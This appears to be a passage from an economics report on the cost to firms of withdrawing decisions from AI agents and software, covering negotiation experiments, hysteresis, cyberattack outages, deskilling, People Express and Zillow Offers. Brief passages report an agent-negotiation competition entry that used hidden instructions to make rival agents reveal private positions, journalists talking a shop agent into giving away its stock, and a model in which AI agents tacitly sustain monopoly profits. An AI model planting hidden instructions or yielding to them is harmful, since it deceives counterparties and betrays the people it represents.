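The percentages for buyers differ so much partly because used goods have no clear market price. Suppose the owner of a bike would accept $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80. If a better negotiator wins an extra tenth of that $50 range, the price moves by $5, or 9% of a $55 bike. Now suppose a supplier would sell a batch of bearings for €9,500, and the manufacturer could get the same batch elsewhere for €10,500. An extra tenth of that range is €100, or 1% of the order. The 1% in the manufacturer's example assumes a range of this size. When several suppliers quote for a standard part, the range is narrow, and even a poor negotiator can't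 lose much. The range may be far wider for custom parts from a single supplier.

The model mattered more than the instructions in both of Anthropic's experiments. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining in Project Deal did not get significantly better prices, although Anthropic acknowledges that a study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts did affect results. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents exchanged books for employees in six offices, the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. A purchasing agent can have the same problem if it isn't told that the factory manager distrusts a certain supplier's steel.

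### People against agents

Replacing a strong agent with an experienced buyer is different from replacing it with a weak agent. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested business students who had just taken a negotiation course against an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. In 89 sessions, a student sold a property to the agent, with only the price to settle. In another 55, a student and the agent negotiated a job offer with several terms, after the students had received extra teaching on that kind of problem. The agent did at least as well as the students.

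How much a firm loses by taking negotiation back from an AI agent depends on both the model and how well the firm had set up the agent. When 23 pairs of students negotiated another job offer, they achieved an average of 87% of the greatest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%. Extra software that tracked the other side's interests and planned tactics raised Claude's result to 90%.

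The students were trained, but they had little at stake beyond course credit, feedback and a lottery prize. They also had only the information in their instructions. A buyer with ten years' experience may know that a supplier has just lost its largest customer and needs the order. An experiment with invented facts cannot measure the value of such knowledge, so this one probably understates what good buyers can do. It may also understate what the newest agents can do.

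Agents have weaknesses that people can exploit. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get a better deal, and that opening offers heavily influenced the outcome. A buyer might therefore do well against such an agent by opening with a low price. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

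AI negotiators can also be exploited by other agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. One successful entry used hidden instructions to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions, which would not work on a human buyer. However, the overall winner prepared rigorously before each of nearly 400 negotiations, which few human buyers could match.

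Competing firms would still face somewhat worse terms if they all went back to human buyers, because their suppliers could keep using AI agents and charge them all a little more. The firms could, however, pass on more of the increase to their customers than one firm could if it withdrew alone.

### When people overrule ordering software

Purchasing involves deciding what to order as well as bargaining. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule its ordering software. The merchants' changes reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

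Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history to use for a new part, while a merchant may have heard from garages which cars are coming in for repair. For an old part, years of sales figures are probably a better guide than a merchant's memory. The retailer could therefore gain by taking back decisions about new parts and leaving the rest to the software.

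L for full withdrawal might be larger than 5.77%, because the merchants in the experiment still had the software's recommendations and could leave most of them alone. Without the software, they would have had to decide about every part themselves, including those where they had no opinion. The experiment also covers only one retailer and predates today's AI agents.

Reviewing an agent's offers before they go out may cause a similar loss. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a game of trading coloured chips with help from an AI, which served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The paper reports an advantage for the delegate and examines how far people's changes to the AI's proposals explain it.

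### How far to trust the estimate

The evidence on purchasing is weaker than the evidence on trading or pricing. The London Stock Exchange's messages record real firms losing races, and economists could observe the market when Coles became slower than its rivals. None of the purchasing studies follows a firm that took the work back from an agent. The savings figures for small contracts come from Pactum and Walmart, and the estimates for large ones come from games. A firm could replace both with figures from its own trial, and should run that trial while it still employs buyers who remember how to negotiate.

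The manufacturer does not need a precise figure, because its buyers would have to do nearly 8% worse than the agent to cause a loss, and in the closest experiment a weak buyer cost 1% to 2%. By contrast, a wholesaler that buys €100 million of goods a year and makes a profit of €1 million would lose its entire profit if its buyers paid 1% more than the agent and it could not raise its own prices.

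## Estimating the cost of restoring human decision-making

The estimates for trading, pricing and purchasing apply only when capable people are ready to take over. A firm that has let its buyers or pricing staff go must first hire or train people who can do the work.

The manufacturer with the purchasing agent needs nine months to hire and train two buyers. Its budget might look like this.

| What is missing | How the manufacturer replaces it | Cost |
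|---|---|---|
| Staff | Recruits two buyers | €20,000 |
| Skill | Pays them for nine months while they learn beside the agent | €90,000 |
| Data | Turns the agent's records into price lists and supplier histories | €15,000 |
| Procedures | Writes ordering rules and spends a week ordering without the agent | €10,000 |

The supplier data need converting because an AI agent may keep a supplier's history as thousands of messages and a score it calculated itself, while a human buyer needs a page showing past prices, late deliveries and who to call. The switch itself costs the manufacturer €135,000. Once the buyers take over, the manufacturer also loses €200,000 a year in profit, which brings the total to €335,000 by the end of their first year, less than half of one year's profit.

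### Why firms do not switch back

A firm may keep its software even after the advantage that led it to switch has disappeared. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays one sum to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running costs by more than the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price falls below its running costs by more than the interest on the exit cost. Between those two prices it carries on as before, an effect economists call hysteresis.

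The same reasoning applies to a firm that changes how it makes decisions. Suppose a hotel would pay €80,000 to move its pricing from a manager to software, and another €80,000 to move back. At 10% interest, each switch costs the equivalent of €8,000 a year. If conditions were never going to change again, the hotel would adopt the software once the software earned €8,000 a year more than a manager would, and drop it once it earned €8,000 a year less.

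Suppose the software's yearly advantage follows a random walk, with a standard deviation of €20,000 over a year. The hotel has a reason to wait, because the advantage might reverse after it has paid to switch. In a version of Dixit's model with these figures, the triggers are about €40,000 in each direction. If the advantage rises from nothing to €45,000, the hotel buys the software. If the supplier then raises its fee and the advantage falls back to nothing, the hotel keeps it, even though conditions are the same as when the manager set the prices. The hotel would return to a manager only when the software earned about €40,000 a year less than a manager would.

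Making the switch cheaper helps less than one might expect. If switching cost €10,000 each way, an eighth as much, the triggers would still be about €19,000. Dixit also found significant hysteresis even when sunk costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a later extension of this theory, adds that established firms are more likely to leave when a change in conditions is lasting. The hotel would therefore have more reason to go back after a permanent rise in the fee than after one bad season.

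The hotel may be able to afford €80,000, so hysteresis alone does not mean it is trapped. But the exit cost in Dixit's model is fixed, while the hotel's would probably rise as its former manager forgot the work or took another job.

### Three companies without their systems

In 2025, cyberattacks forced three large companies to do without important computer systems while their competitors kept theirs. There are no comparable figures for a company that chose to give up systems on this scale alone, although the attacks disabled much more than decision-making software.

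The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) disconnected its warehouse systems and stopped taking online orders from late April to early June 2025. Staff took over forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. According to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), food sales still rose 7.8%, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company blames most of the fall on manual stock allocation, which increased waste and price cuts on unsold food. At the old margin, the food business would have made roughly £140 million more than the £89 million it made.

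Taking back decisions about how much food to send to each shop cost M&S about 3% of food sales. This is the most useful figure from the three attacks, because these decisions are close to the kind that firms delegate. M&S could bear the loss, but a grocer with a 2% margin would have become unprofitable. The true cost of manual allocation was somewhat lower, since the figure also includes new packaging and payroll charges. A firm that automated ten years ago might do worse, because M&S had finished introducing its forecasting and allocation system only the year before, and many of its staff had probably done the work without it recently.

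M&S lost more in clothing and home goods, where online sales fell 42.9%, but that was mainly because customers couldn't place orders. In May the company estimated that the attack would reduce operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings, RTÉ reported. Its adjusted profit for the full year fell 23.8% to £671.4 million, according to its *PRELIMINARY RESULTS FOR THE 52 WEEKS ENDED 28 MARCH 2026* (2026). That figure includes £100 million from insurers but excludes £131.3 million in costs related to the attack. Profit in the second half was 4.1% higher than a year earlier.

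The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down all its systems worldwide after a cyberattack at the start of September 2025 and began restarting production in phases on 8 October. JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items for July to September, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, plus £196 million in costs from the attack. Production was back to normal by mid-November, but getting cars to dealers around the world took longer. In the last three months of the year, the company's revenue was 39% lower than a year before, and it lost another £310 million (JLR, 2026).

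American tariffs, weak sales in China and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed to the loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. JLR survived partly because it arranged £3.5 billion in additional credit, some of it with a state guarantee. A smaller manufacturer with the same fallback capacity might have run out of money.

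The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost its order processing and shipping systems to a cyberattack on 29 September. Its factories restarted after a week, but staff were still taking orders and arranging shipments by hand in November. In October, soft-drink revenue was around 60% of the previous year's (Best, 2025, *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack*). Beer revenue was over 90%, even though Asahi was shipping only about a tenth of its usual range of beer products (Just Food, *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack*). It concentrated on best sellers such as Super Dry. Kirin's beer sales rose 19% that month, so Asahi may have lost some customers to a rival whose systems still worked. In late November, Asahi was aiming to restore its logistics by February (The Star, 2025, *Super Dry maker Asahi aims to restore logistics by February following cyberattack*).

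A planned withdrawal should cost much less than these attacks did. None of the companies had months to prepare, and they had to pay to investigate the attack and repair their systems. They also lost warehouse, ordering or invoicing systems that a firm would keep if it only stopped using a pricing program or a purchasing agent. But the figures may be too low because everyone expected the systems to come back, so staff could put up with long hours, and customers with half-empty shelves, for a few months.

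The attacks also show that companies differ in how well they can fall back on manual work. M&S had staff who could allocate food, though they wasted more of it. Asahi's staff could process orders by hand if the product range was small enough. In its results, JLR did not describe any manual way of building cars during the shutdown. The manufacturer could learn from Asahi by deciding in advance which 200 parts its buyers would order first if the agent stopped working.

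### How skill fades

A 2025 study of Polish doctors is the best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

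Loss of skill may explain only part of this large drop of 6 percentage points. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since this kind of AI usually increases detection, a change in workload or in the patients probably contributed to the drop.

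An earlier experiment with pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or working out the next navigational step.

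Pricing and purchasing consist mostly of such thinking, so firms could face the same difficulties as the pilots. But the percentages from the colonoscopy study don't apply to firms. Those doctors kept examining patients, whereas a pricing manager whose work has gone entirely to software gets no practice. The manager may also relearn faster, because sales figures arrive the next day, while a doctor seldom finds out about a missed growth. Neither study measured how quickly skill returns with practice, which a firm would need to know to estimate its rebuilding cost.

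### Who trains the next buyers

Staff can only relearn a job they once learned, and a firm may stop training them before it hands the job to an AI agent. Suppose it costs the manufacturer €30,000 to train a junior buyer, who then earns it an extra €10,000 a year. The training pays for itself after three years. If the manufacturer expects an agent to take over in two, it would lose €10,000 on each buyer it trained, so it stops training now, before the agent has placed any orders.

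Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that automating entry-level tasks reduces the number of experts some years later, because people become experts by doing routine work. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts may also speed up their own replacement by recording what they know as training data, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". These arguments are theoretical. But they also suggest that practice in AI simulations could shorten the time it takes to master a job, which would make human fallback capacity cheaper to rebuild.

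A firm could also treat training as insurance. If the manufacturer estimates a 5% chance each year of having to stop its agent suddenly, and a trained buyer on staff would save it €400,000 if that happened, keeping one is worth €20,000 a year. That would cover a third of a buyer's wages, so the buyer's other work would have to justify the remaining two-thirds. Firms that plan to hire experienced buyers from competitors avoid this cost, but their plan fails if the competitors have also stopped training people.

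### Managers with no reason to intervene

Even a firm with the staff and skill to change course may leave its AI alone because profits are good. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent picks from a long list of options and updates its forecasts from the result, but learns nothing about the options it didn't choose. The paper proves that the agents' forecasts eventually become almost exactly right for the options they choose, but can stay wrong forever for options they haven't tried.

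In the paper's example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each firm's agent initially estimates a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units and 778 from making 30, so it chooses 22.5. When both firms do this, the price is 55 and each earns 1,013. This is more than the agents estimated, so they keep choosing 22.5. A firm that switched to 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125, but its agent never tries this because its estimate for 30 units is still 778. The two firms end up sharing a monopoly's profit without communicating or threatening each other.

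Managers in the model can intervene by paying to search for a new business model and adding it to the agent's list. Suppose a search has an even chance of finding a way to save €1 million a year, and that the search and the disruption it causes cost €1 million. If the search succeeds, the firm makes no profit for two years while the agents relearn. The manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the market will then return to high profits, and discounts future money by 10% a year. Under Neshenko and Ryall's formula, a firm that earns €1 million a year should search, but one that earns €2 million should not, because it has more to lose during those two years. Switching the agent off is a bigger step, but managers could be reluctant to do it for the same reason.

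The formula may exaggerate managers' reluctance, because a real firm would probably keep some of its profit while the agents relearned. It may also understate that reluctance, because if the market turns competitive it deducts only an amount equal to the saving, although the paper describes profits falling almost to zero. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that people can think of options that the AI cannot, which they call their most controversial assumption.

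The managers in this model could afford to intervene, so their inaction is no evidence for premise 4, that the firm could not bear the loss. But their inaction makes the cost of withdrawal harder to estimate. If a hotel's software has never charged less than €90 for a room, nobody can tell from the hotel's records how many rooms a manager would have filled at €75.

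## Airline yield management and the collapse of People Express

Business schools often teach that People Express, a low-fare American airline that flew from 1981 to 1987, failed because its rivals had yield management software and it did not. This software uses forecasts to calculate how many seats to sell at each fare. If this explanation of the collapse is right, it is good evidence for premise 4, because it shows that a firm can fail for lack of software its rivals have.

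### Littlewood's rule

Holidaymakers tend to book early and fly only if the ticket is cheap, while business travellers book late and pay more. If an airline sells cheap seats to everyone who asks, holidaymakers fill the plane before business travellers book, but if it holds back too many seats, some go empty. In 1972 Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for how many to hold back. The airline should keep reserving seats for full-fare passengers until the chance of selling one more at the full fare falls to the discount fare divided by the full fare.

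For example, an airline might sell seats on a 120-seat plane at a full fare of $200 and a discount fare of $80. Full-fare demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 40 passengers and a standard deviation of 12, and holidaymakers will buy every seat offered at $80. Selling a seat at the discount brings in $80 for certain. Holding it back brings in, on average, $200 multiplied by the chance that a full-fare passenger will want it. The 30th seat held back has an 80% chance of selling at full fare, so it is worth $160 and the airline should keep it. The 43rd has a 40% chance and is worth $80, while the 44th is worth only $74. So the airline holds back 43 seats and offers the other 77 at the discount.

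Full-fare demand sometimes falls short of the 43 protected seats, so the airline sells an average of 36.56 of them. Its expected revenue is 77 × $80 + 36.56 × $200, or about $13,470, compared with $9,600 if it sold all 120 seats at $80. In the derivation taught at the University of Padua, the formula requires only the two fares and a forecast of full-fare demand, not a forecast of discount demand.

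| Seats protected for full fare | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | $9,600 |
| 30 | $12,930 |
| 40 | $13,440 |
| 43 | $13,470 |
| 60 | $12,750 |

Most of the gain comes from having two fares and a sensible limit on the cheaper one. A manager who protected 40 seats because that is the average full-fare demand would give up only $30 a flight. Forecasts matter more when demand differs between flights. If expected full-fare demand is 20 passengers on one flight and 60 on another, protecting 40 seats on both brings in about 8% less than choosing the right number for each.

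American Airlines began research on this problem in the early 1960s. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes the airline's system, which has three parts. Overbooking sets how many more tickets than seats to sell, to allow for no-shows. Discount allocation sets how many seats to sell at each fare, which is Littlewood's problem with more than two fares. Traffic management divides seats between passengers taking a single flight and those connecting to another, because a cheap ticket on a short flight may take the seat of someone who would pay far more for a connecting trip.

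Smith and colleagues report that American itself estimated yield management was worth $1.4 billion over three years and expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year after that. The estimate covers years after People Express had gone. American did not fully automate the system until 1988. Before that, its staff compared actual bookings with forecasts and adjusted the number of seats at each fare themselves. American's advantage in 1985 therefore came from people with good data and computers, and only partly from handing decisions to software.

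The $1.4 billion is also a poor estimate of what American would have lost if it alone had stopped using yield management. According to FlightGlobal's account of a later simulation by Boeing and MIT, earlier estimates of the gains from yield management were based on a single airline and left out its competitors.

### Six years of People Express

People Express flew from a run-down terminal in Newark, New Jersey, and charged passengers $3 to check a bag and 50 cents for a cup of coffee. It offered two fares to most destinations, peak and off-peak, and sold few tickets in advance, according to TIME's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986). Everyone on a flight paid much the same. The airline could charge low fares because its costs were low. The Los Angeles Times' *People Express, Frontier Unit Slash Air Fares* (1986) reported that in February 1986 one of its managers put them at 5.2 cents to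 fly one seat one mile, compared with more than 7 cents at American.

On 17 January 1985, American Airlines announced its Ultimate Super Saver fares. A one-way ticket from Chicago to Los Angeles fell from $403 to $109, according to The Flying Moose's *How American Airlines weaponised data*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air-fare discounts produce a bumpy ride for airline investors* (1985) reported that some coach fares fell by as much as 70% and that the other major airlines immediately matched the cuts. The big airlines usually required passengers to buy discount tickets in advance and charged those who did not fly a penalty of up to half the price. Most business travellers could not accept these terms, so they kept paying higher fares. Holidaymakers could now fly on a full-service airline for about what People Express charged.

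That autumn, People Express bought Frontier, a conventional airline based in Denver, for about $300 million. Frontier was already in a fare war with United and Continental. In February 1986 People Express announced that it would turn Frontier into a no-frills airline. The move drove away many of Frontier's customers, and People Express soon had to bring back meals and other services. In June People Express put itself up for sale, in whole or in part. Frontier stopped flying in August. Texas Air, Continental's parent company, bought People Express, which Continental absorbed on 1 February 1987.

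| Quarter | People Express's profit or loss | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 1985 | about –$19 million | American launches its new fares |
| April–June 1985 | $13 million | Strike at United |
| July–September 1985 | $16.5 million | – |
| October–December 1985 | –$32.4 million | People Express buys Frontier |
| January–March 1986 | –$58 million | Frontier drops its frills |
| April–June 1986 | –$74.5 million | People Express seeks a buyer |
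| July–September 1986 | –$113 million | Frontier stops flying |

The figures for the second quarter of each year and the first quarter of 1986 come from the Los Angeles Times' *People Express Takes Record Loss* (1986). TIME put the loss for the first half of 1985 at $5.7 million, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $19 million. The third-quarter profit for 1985 comes from a table in the Piedmont Aviation Employee Newsletter's *Accounting changes, lower fuel prices Contribute to 3rd quarter results* (1986). The loss for the last quarter of 1985, which includes Frontier, comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *The turbulence People Express flew into* (1986).

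### What caused the losses

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the usual explanation for the collapse, quoting Donald Burr, who founded and ran People Express. Burr said the airline had been profitable from the day it started until American introduced its fares, and then "we tipped right over into losing $50 million a month."

Newspapers of the time reported much smaller losses. The Los Angeles Times' *People Express Posts $113-Million Loss* put the loss for the first nine months of 1986 at $245 million, or about $27 million a month. Even in the worst quarter, the airline lost only $38 million a month. In the first half of the year, $50 million was closer to its loss per quarter than per month. Taylor's *The Rise and Fall of People Express* points out that the airline had also made a small loss in its first year.

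The timing of the losses is a bigger problem for Burr's account. In the two quarters after American launched its fares, People Express made a total profit of almost $30 million. Some of this was luck, since People Express probably gained passengers from the strike at United. Republic Airlines (1986) told its shareholders that such passengers had inflated its own traffic in the second quarter of 1985. But the strike ended in June, and People Express earned more in the following three months. Its large losses began only after it bought Frontier.

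Frontier accounts for roughly half of the losses in 1986. It was losing $10 million a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream*. At that rate, it would have lost $60 million in the first half of the year. Costs related to disposing of it added $55.5 million in the third quarter. Subtracting both from $245 million leaves about $130 million for the rest of the group, which includes any interest on the money borrowed to buy Frontier and losses at two smaller airlines People Express had bought.

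People Express had also bought planes faster than it could fill them. TIME reported that it filled 75% of its seats in 1983 but only 60% in the first half of 1986, when it needed 65% to break even. Burr said at the time that the airline was offering more seats than the public wanted. It had started on routes with little competition, such as Newark to Buffalo. Taylor thinks the major airlines would probably have left it alone if it had kept to such routes, but it moved into Chicago, Dallas and Atlanta, where United, American and Delta were strong.

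Computer reservation systems did not protect the other airlines from the fare war. United and TWA both had large ones, but in the first quarter of 1986 United lost $103 million and TWA lost $170 million. The Los Angeles Times' *1st Quarter Worst Ever for U.S. Airlines, Report Says* (1986) reported that the 30 largest American carriers together had an operating loss of $664 million in their worst quarter up to then. They carried 11% more traffic but earned 9% less per passenger-mile. United's chairman blamed excess capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Low Fares Here to Stay, Chairman of UAL Says*.

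Southwest, by contrast, made $7.1 million in the same quarter. D Magazine describes Southwest as favouring peak and off-peak pricing, much like People Express. An airline with simple fares could therefore survive the fare war if it kept its costs low and chose its routes carefully.

There is still a good case that People Express's lack of a yield management system was decisive. American's costs per seat-mile were at least 35% higher than those of People Express, so it could not have matched $99 fares on every seat for long. But on the 120-seat plane, charging two fares and limiting the number of cheaper seats brings in 40% more than a flat $80 fare, enough to offset American's higher costs. *Eight Years of U.S. Airline Deregulation* (Spencer and Cassell, 1987) argues that across the industry, computerised reservation systems let the stronger airlines cut prices selectively, while the new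 airlines cut all their fares.

American's fares may also have contributed indirectly to the losses from Frontier and from empty seats. Burr told his staff that the airline had to buy Frontier to become big enough to survive. If he would not have bought it without pressure from American, the fares partly caused the losses it brought. People Express filled fewer of its seats partly because it had added so many, but also because some of its passengers could now fly on American for the same price. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Airlines Fire Another Salvo in Holiday Fare War* reported that American and United cut fares again in January 1986, by up to 75%. The heavy losses of that winter therefore followed new discounts as well as the purchase of Frontier.

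By the summer of 1986, the other airlines had recovered. In the third quarter, 13 of the 14 carriers in the Piedmont Aviation Employee Newsletter's table made money, including United and TWA, while People Express lost $113 million. Even without the costs of disposing of Frontier, it would have lost more than $57 million. This is the best evidence for the usual explanation, because excess capacity in the industry cannot explain why People Express lost money when the other carriers made money. But by then it was public knowledge that People Express was for sale, which gave travellers a reason to book with other airlines, and its planes were only 45% full.

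People Express tried to change its pricing. At the end of July 1986, according to Stars and Stripes' *people express to Cut Back flights* (1986), it announced that it would replace its peak and off-peak fares with an unrestricted fare, a cheaper fare on a limited number of seats, and an advance-purchase fare with a 50% cancellation penalty. The new fares took effect in September, two weeks before Texas Air agreed to buy the company, so nobody can tell whether they would have worked. Burr had seen the danger, at least in retrospect, and Donovan quotes him as calling yield management "a shot across our bow".

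Besides helping the big airlines forecast demand, the reservation systems connected them to at least 20,000 travel agents. People Express was not due to add its flights to American's and United's systems until later in the summer of 1986. The big airlines had frequent-flyer schemes too, which Taylor thinks may have hurt People Express most. Passengers had also heard about lost baggage and overbooked flights at People Express. None of the accounts separates these effects from the effect of controlling how many seats to sell at each fare.

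The lack of a yield management system probably cost People Express a good deal of money on the routes where it competed with American and United, but the evidence does not show that this loss alone would have ruined it. The airline reduced the loss it could absorb, B, just as its need for money was growing. If it had been able to raise $300 million and keep the cash instead of buying Frontier, the money would have covered its other losses for about 21 months at the 1986 rate. That might have been enough time to shrink the airline and install its own system.

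### Lacking a system and giving one up

People Express never had a yield management system, so its collapse can show only the harm of lacking one. Firms that had such systems and dropped them are a better test of what happens when a firm gives one up.

An airline could lose less revenue by giving up a yield management system than by never having had one. If American had switched off its forecasts in 1985, it would still have had years of booking records, its links to travel agents, and different fares for early and late bookers. Its staff could have set a rough limit on cheap seats by hand. On the two flights that expect 20 and 60 full-fare passengers, using the same limit for both costs 8% of revenue, while selling every seat at $80 costs 29%. People Express was closer to selling every seat at one price, while an airline that returned the decision to people would be closer to using the same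 limit on both flights, if it still had staff who understood the routes.

Even the smaller loss would be serious for an airline. Piedmont had revenue of $476 million and expenses of $430 million in the third quarter of 1986, according to the Piedmont Aviation Employee Newsletter. If its revenue had fallen by 8% and its expenses had stayed the same, the $46 million difference would have shrunk to about $8 million. People Express had set its wages and services to suit its simple fares, but a conventional airline that gave up yield management would still have its existing costs. The 8% comes from two invented flights, however, and a real airline's loss would depend on how much demand varies between its flights and how well its staff could predict the differences.

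### Later attempts at simpler fares

American Airlines tried more than once to simplify its fares. In April 1983 it priced all its routes by the mile and offered only four or five fare categories on each flight, according to D Magazine. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Air Fares Aimed at Cutting Confusion* explains that this and other early attempts failed when airlines short of cash started price wars.

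The best-known attempt was Value Pricing, which American introduced in April 1992. It left four fares on each route: first class, unrestricted coach, and two discount fares for booking 7 or 21 days ahead. The number of fares in American's reservation system fell from 500,000 to 70,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Unveils Radical Plan to Cut Fares* (1992). Unrestricted coach fares fell by an average of 38%. American expected to lose about $100 million in the second quarter but eventually to gain $300 million to $350 million a year. It also hoped to save $25 million a year by moving about 600 employees to other work.

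Most of the large airlines adopted the new structure at once, but TWA, which was in bankruptcy, undercut it within days. Less than two months after the launch, Northwest let an adult fly free with a child, and American responded with a half-price sale on many holiday tickets, which the other major airlines matched. Analysts disagreed about whether the simple structure was collapsing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Air's Half-Price Sale Spurs Fare War*. American's chairman, Robert Crandall, had called the change permanent, but the airline abandoned it before the end of the year.

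American continued to use yield management under Value Pricing. It still limited the number of cheap seats, but the fares used in the calculation changed. If the full fare on the 120-seat plane falls by 38%, from $200 to $124, and nothing else changes, Littlewood's rule protects 35 seats instead of 43. American hoped that more business travellers would buy the cheaper unrestricted tickets, in which case the rule would protect more seats again. The failure of Value Pricing is therefore little evidence of whether people could have set the limits instead of software. It does suggest that one large airline can't keep a whole market on a simpler way of pricing if a rival that needs cash can gain by departing from it.

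Delta tried something similar in January 2005, when it cut its most expensive fares by half or more in many cases and capped one-way tickets at $499. All its competitors matched the new fares, according to AviationPros' *Shift in Business Airfares Helped American Airlines* (2006), though American set its own cap at $699 because it feared that a lower one would make some flights sell out before its late-booking corporate customers could buy tickets. Analysts had thought the change could cost American as much as $600 million in revenue, but its head of revenue management said a year later that it had hurt less than the airline feared. Delta filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2005, after a sharp rise in fuel prices, so its results don't show how much the simpler fares cost it.

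## Firms that gave up algorithmic decisions

People Express failed without a system that its rivals had. Several other firms had systems of their own and gave them up. In each case, it helps to know whether the system was making money, whether it was central to the business, and whether rivals kept theirs. It also helps to know why the firm stopped using the system, what it lost by doing so, and whether it later returned to algorithmic decisions.

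### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and makes its profit largely by finding customers for estate agents. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner asked for an offer online, and software estimated what the home would sell for. After an inspection, Zillow bought the home, repaired it and put it up for sale.

From February 2021, Zillow let some homeowners accept its published automated estimate, the Zestimate, as an initial cash offer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Zillow had raised its software's offers that year to buy more homes, and had given its pricing experts less say over those offers. People still inspected the homes, but Zillow had delegated much of the pricing decision to software.

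Zillow's profit on each home was a small difference between two large sums. Suppose the software forecast that a home would sell for $420,000, and Zillow paid $400,000 for it and $15,000 for repairs and selling costs. Zillow would make $5,000 if the forecast was right, but lose $7,600 if the home sold for 3% less than forecast.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At the start of November it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. A day after that news came out, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

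Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices were far harder to forecast than expected. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company also gave up home-buying because it thought the business would be consistently profitable only on a very large scale, which would require too much of its shareholders' money.

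Zillow Offers brought in $6 billion of Zillow's $8.1 billion in revenue in 2021, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022), but the division that bought homes lost $320 million in 2020 and $881 million in 2021 (Grice, 2022). The division that runs the website made $407 million before tax in the first nine months of 2021. Zillow also had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so it could absorb a large loss.

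Most of the $304 million came from homes Zillow had already overpaid for, so it would have lost that money even if it had kept the service open. About 2,000 people, a quarter of the workforce, lost their jobs because of the closure, according to Fortune (2022). Zillow also had to pay for homes it had already agreed to buy. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it did not yet own when it announced the closure.

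During the closure, Zillow Group sold its homes faster than planned and at higher prices than expected. Write-downs for the two quarters came to $405 million, about $160 million less than it had forecast, according to GeekWire. Zillow's net loss fell from $528 million in 2021 to $101 million in 2022, and by 2025 the company was making small quarterly profits.

Zillow stopped buying homes altogether rather than returning the decisions to people, so its exit doesn't show how well human buyers would have done the software's work. It kept the Zestimate, its automated estimate of home values. Zillow has not gone back to buying homes, and in 2022 it agreed to refer sellers who wanted a quick cash offer to Opendoor, the largest company in that business.

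### Redfin and Opendoor

Redfin, a brokerage that also runs a property website, kept its own, smaller home-buying service for another year. It closed the service in November 2022, after rising interest rates ended the housing boom, and cut 13% of its staff. Glenn Kelman, its chief executive, told employees that buying homes took a lot of money and risk for an uncertain benefit. Redfin survived, and the mortgage company Rocket bought it in 2025.

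Opendoor kept buying homes and was still doing so at the start of 2026. It lost about $660 million in 2021, almost $1.4 billion in 2022 and about $670 million over the next two years combined.

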